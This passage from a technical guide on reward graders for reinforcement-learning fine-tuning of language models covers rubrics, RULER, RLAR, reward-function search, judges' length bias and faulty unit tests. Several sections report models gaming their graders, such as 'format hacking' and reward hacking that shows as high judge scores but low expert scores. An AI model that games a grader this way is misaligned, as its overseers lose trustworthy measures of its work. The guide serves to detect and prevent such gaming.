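| Mentions how to store the medicine (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Answer B has the wrong dose but scores the same as answer A. A practitioner who uses explicit weights should therefore give no credit unless an answer meets the essential criteria, as with the verdict in the security example. Real rubrics have more criteria, which makes the problem worse if most are minor points that are easy to mention.

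The implicit version did better overall in the experiments, perhaps because a judge can treat a wrong dose as disqualifying. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO and compared rubrics with a judge that simply rated each answer. The best rubric method produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics also helped smaller judges agree better with human preferences, which matters to anyone paying for thousands of judgements.

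The HealthBench figure probably overstates the method's benefit, since that test also grades answers with rubrics. A model that has learned to cover many separate points should do well on it. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, where covering more points doesn't raise the score.

Rubrics written without reference answers produced worse models, so the expert still has a job, though a smaller one. She needs to supply good answers, or at least read a sample of the rubrics and remove criteria that are wrong or trivial.

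### RULER: a ready-made judge

RULER, which OpenPipe released in 2025, doesn't need reference answers or a task-specific rubric. It shows a judge several attempts at the same task side by side, along with the instructions the model received, and the judge gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1. This suits GRPO because only score differences within a group of attempts affect training. Comparing attempts may also be easier for the judge than scoring each one on its own.

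OpenPipe reports that models trained with RULER did better than models trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, based on very few tasks, and it doesn't show how well RULER would work for someone whose instructions are vague.

Because the scores are relative, the judge may also give a high score to the least bad of several bad attempts, and GRPO will reinforce it. An average score of 0.6 at the end of training can't be compared with 0.6 at the start, because the judge scored different attempts. A practitioner who uses RULER therefore needs another measure to tell whether the model is improving.

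### Letting software choose the grader

A model trained to do mathematics, write code, translate and chat needs a different grader for each task. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents choose a grader for each prompt from a small initial library. If none suits the prompt, the agents search Hugging Face's public collection for a specialised reward model or write a checking program, then test the new grader before adding it to the library.

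Feng and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, on a mixture of the four kinds of task. They compared RLAR with GPT-5 as a judge, with hand-picked graders for each kind of task, and with several existing reward models, including Seed-X. The table shows average scores over nine tests. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and is calculated from the published results.

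| Grader | Llama | Qwen | Qwen without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 29.1 | 28.8 |
| Seed-X reward model | 17.3 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| Hand-picked graders | 33.6 | 44.4 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 | 40.1 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 | 41.3 |

RLAR's reported gains of 10.4% and 61.9% are relative to the models before training. Relative to training with the GPT-5 judge, the gains are about 5% and 3%. The savings are more impressive, since training with RLAR used 24 million paid input and output tokens and 72 GPU hours, compared with 120 million tokens and 288 GPU hours for the GPT-5 judge.

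The last column matters because Qwen scored 0 on GSM8K after training with Seed-X or either of two other reward models. The instructions required a row of hash signs before the answer to a GSM8K problem and a box around the answer to problems from a second mathematics set. The trained models put every answer in a box. Feng and colleagues call this format hacking, and the reward models did fail to enforce the instructions. But after training with Seed-X, Qwen's score on the second set rose from 20% to 73%, the highest of any method, so the zero on GSM8K seems to reflect missing hash signs more than wrong answers. Seed-X failed more seriously on Llama, whose translations no longer had any measurable overlap with the references.

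Choosing a suitable grader did help in a separate test. An agent chose which of 50 reward models to use for each of 400 questions, which had one good answer and three bad ones. The chosen model identified the good answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single reward model and 78.4% for a random choice. Averaging the scores of all 50 gave only 51.5%, so combining many reward models does not replace choosing a good one. The agent relies partly on developers' descriptions of their own reward models, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading description could lead it to choose badly.

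### Searching for better reward functions

RLAR chooses graders without first measuring how well they train a model. A slower approach is to train with each candidate and keep the best, as Eureka does for robots. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) tried this on GSM8K in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. A language model wrote ten reward functions per round for five rounds. The software trained a small Llama model with each one and gave the language model the rankings before the next round. The search took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card.

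Every candidate was added to three fixed rewards for format and accuracy, where format can outweigh accuracy. A perfectly formatted output earns 5 points, a correct answer adds 3, and a clearly wrong one subtracts 1.5, so a clearly wrong answer in perfect format still scores 3.5. Once every output in a group has the right format, the format points cancel out, so they matter mainly early in training.

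The measure of success was F1, which combines precision and recall in a number from 0 to 1. The fixed rewards alone gave 0.609. The best single addition raised this to 0.787, and the best combination reached 0.795, with 66% of answers correct. Three new training runs with that combination averaged 0.785, so the result wasn't due to one lucky run.

However, Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates on the same 1,319 test questions used for the final scores. Picking the best of 50 favours reward functions that happen to suit those questions, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller than reported. Most of the candidates were also of little use. Their average F1 was 0.596 in the first round, slightly below the fixed rewards alone, and 0.632 in the last.

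A combination of five randomly drawn rewards reached only 0.047, which shows that adding rewards carelessly can ruin training. The researchers also take this as proof that feeding the rankings back to the language model produced the improvement, but to test that, they would have had to generate 50 reward functions without the feedback and compare the best of those.

### Judges that prefer longer answers

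In the RLAR experiments, Feng and colleagues report that models trained with the GPT-5 judge wrote outputs about 30% longer than models trained partly on rules. The gap in their results table is larger. Qwen's average output length was 1,462 with the judge, 986 with RLAR and 693 with the hand-picked graders.

Longer answers may be better answers, of course. The translation results suggest that the judge was rewarding something else as well. Feng and colleagues graded Llama's translations on one set both with GPT-5 and with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences match a reference translation:

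| Training | GPT-5's rating | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| RLAR | 74.8 | 26.7 |

The model trained on GPT-5's judgments improved when GPT-5 judged it, but not on BLEU. RLAR shows the opposite pattern, and its agents can use BLEU-like measures as graders. Each model did best on the kind of measure it may have trained on, so we can't tell from either score which translations human readers would prefer.

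Outputs can grow longer because of the training formula rather than the judge. The original GRPO formula divides each output's effect by its length, so it penalizes each word of a long, bad answer less than each word of a short, bad one. TRL's default formula avoids this. If a model's outputs keep getting longer, practitioners should check which formula they are using before rewriting the judge's instructions.

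### Tests that reject correct work

Exact checks don't depend on a judge's taste, but they can mark correct answers wrong. Hugging Face's guide includes a short program that finds the boxed answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with the reference. The program stops at the first closing brace, so it cuts off a LaTeX fraction such as `\frac{1}{2}` and marks a correct answer of one half wrong. It also gives 0 to "2.0" if the reference is "2".

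Unit tests have the same weakness on a larger scale. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, with each solution graded by running tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole set is presumably lower, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty. Even if all the other problems are sound, about one in six of the 500 is faulty, although people had already checked the set for quality.

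A faulty test makes a model look worse than it is on a benchmark, and in training it also gives the model wrong feedback. Suppose four outputs all solve a problem, but only the first happens to use a function name that the test expects. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives the first output an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, which discourages three correct solutions.

### Testing and revising a grader

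A practitioner can find many of these faults before training by grading outputs whose quality she already knows. OpenAI recommends having experts rank several answers and checking that the grader puts them in the same order, which is the same idea as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. For the security example, a useful set would include:

- an answer written by an expert
- the same answer in different words
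- the same answer padded to twice its length
- a fluent explanation with the wrong verdict
- a passage copied from the policy that doesn't answer the question

The first three should get about the same score and the last two should get much less. OpenAI's instructions would fail the second test, because they allow a lower score for rewording. Grading each answer several times is also worthwhile. If a judge's scores for one answer vary by 0.1, a difference of 0.1 between two answers means very little.

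This test also catches plain programming mistakes. One example in Hugging Face's guide trains a model on mathematics and programming together. The data labels the programming problems "code", but the reward function checks for "coding", so it grades none of them. Scoring a single correct program would reveal the error.

Some tasks need changes before any grader will work. OpenAI advises checking that experts working independently reach the same answers, since a grader can't be accurate without an agreed right answer. The task should also be hard to guess. A model that picks one of the three security verdicts at random will be right a third of the time, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

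The first training run should be short. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. TRL records the average score from each reward function separately, along with output length and the share of outputs in groups where every output got the same score. If the total rises only because of the format reward, the model isn't getting better at the task. The practitioner should also read the highest-scoring outputs at regular intervals, because exploited weaknesses will appear there first. She should add each new trick she finds to the set of known answers to check whether the next version of the grader catches it.

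She also needs a measure that isn't used in training. According to OpenAI, the typical sign of reward hacking is a high score from the model grader and a low one from human experts. Having an expert grade fifty outputs every few days may be enough to reveal a large gap. A second model judge is cheaper, but it may share the first one's bias toward long answers. She also shouldn't use the separate measure to choose between graders. If she uses it to pick the best of many versions, as Ahmadi and colleagues did with their test questions, she'll need fresh examples for the final check.
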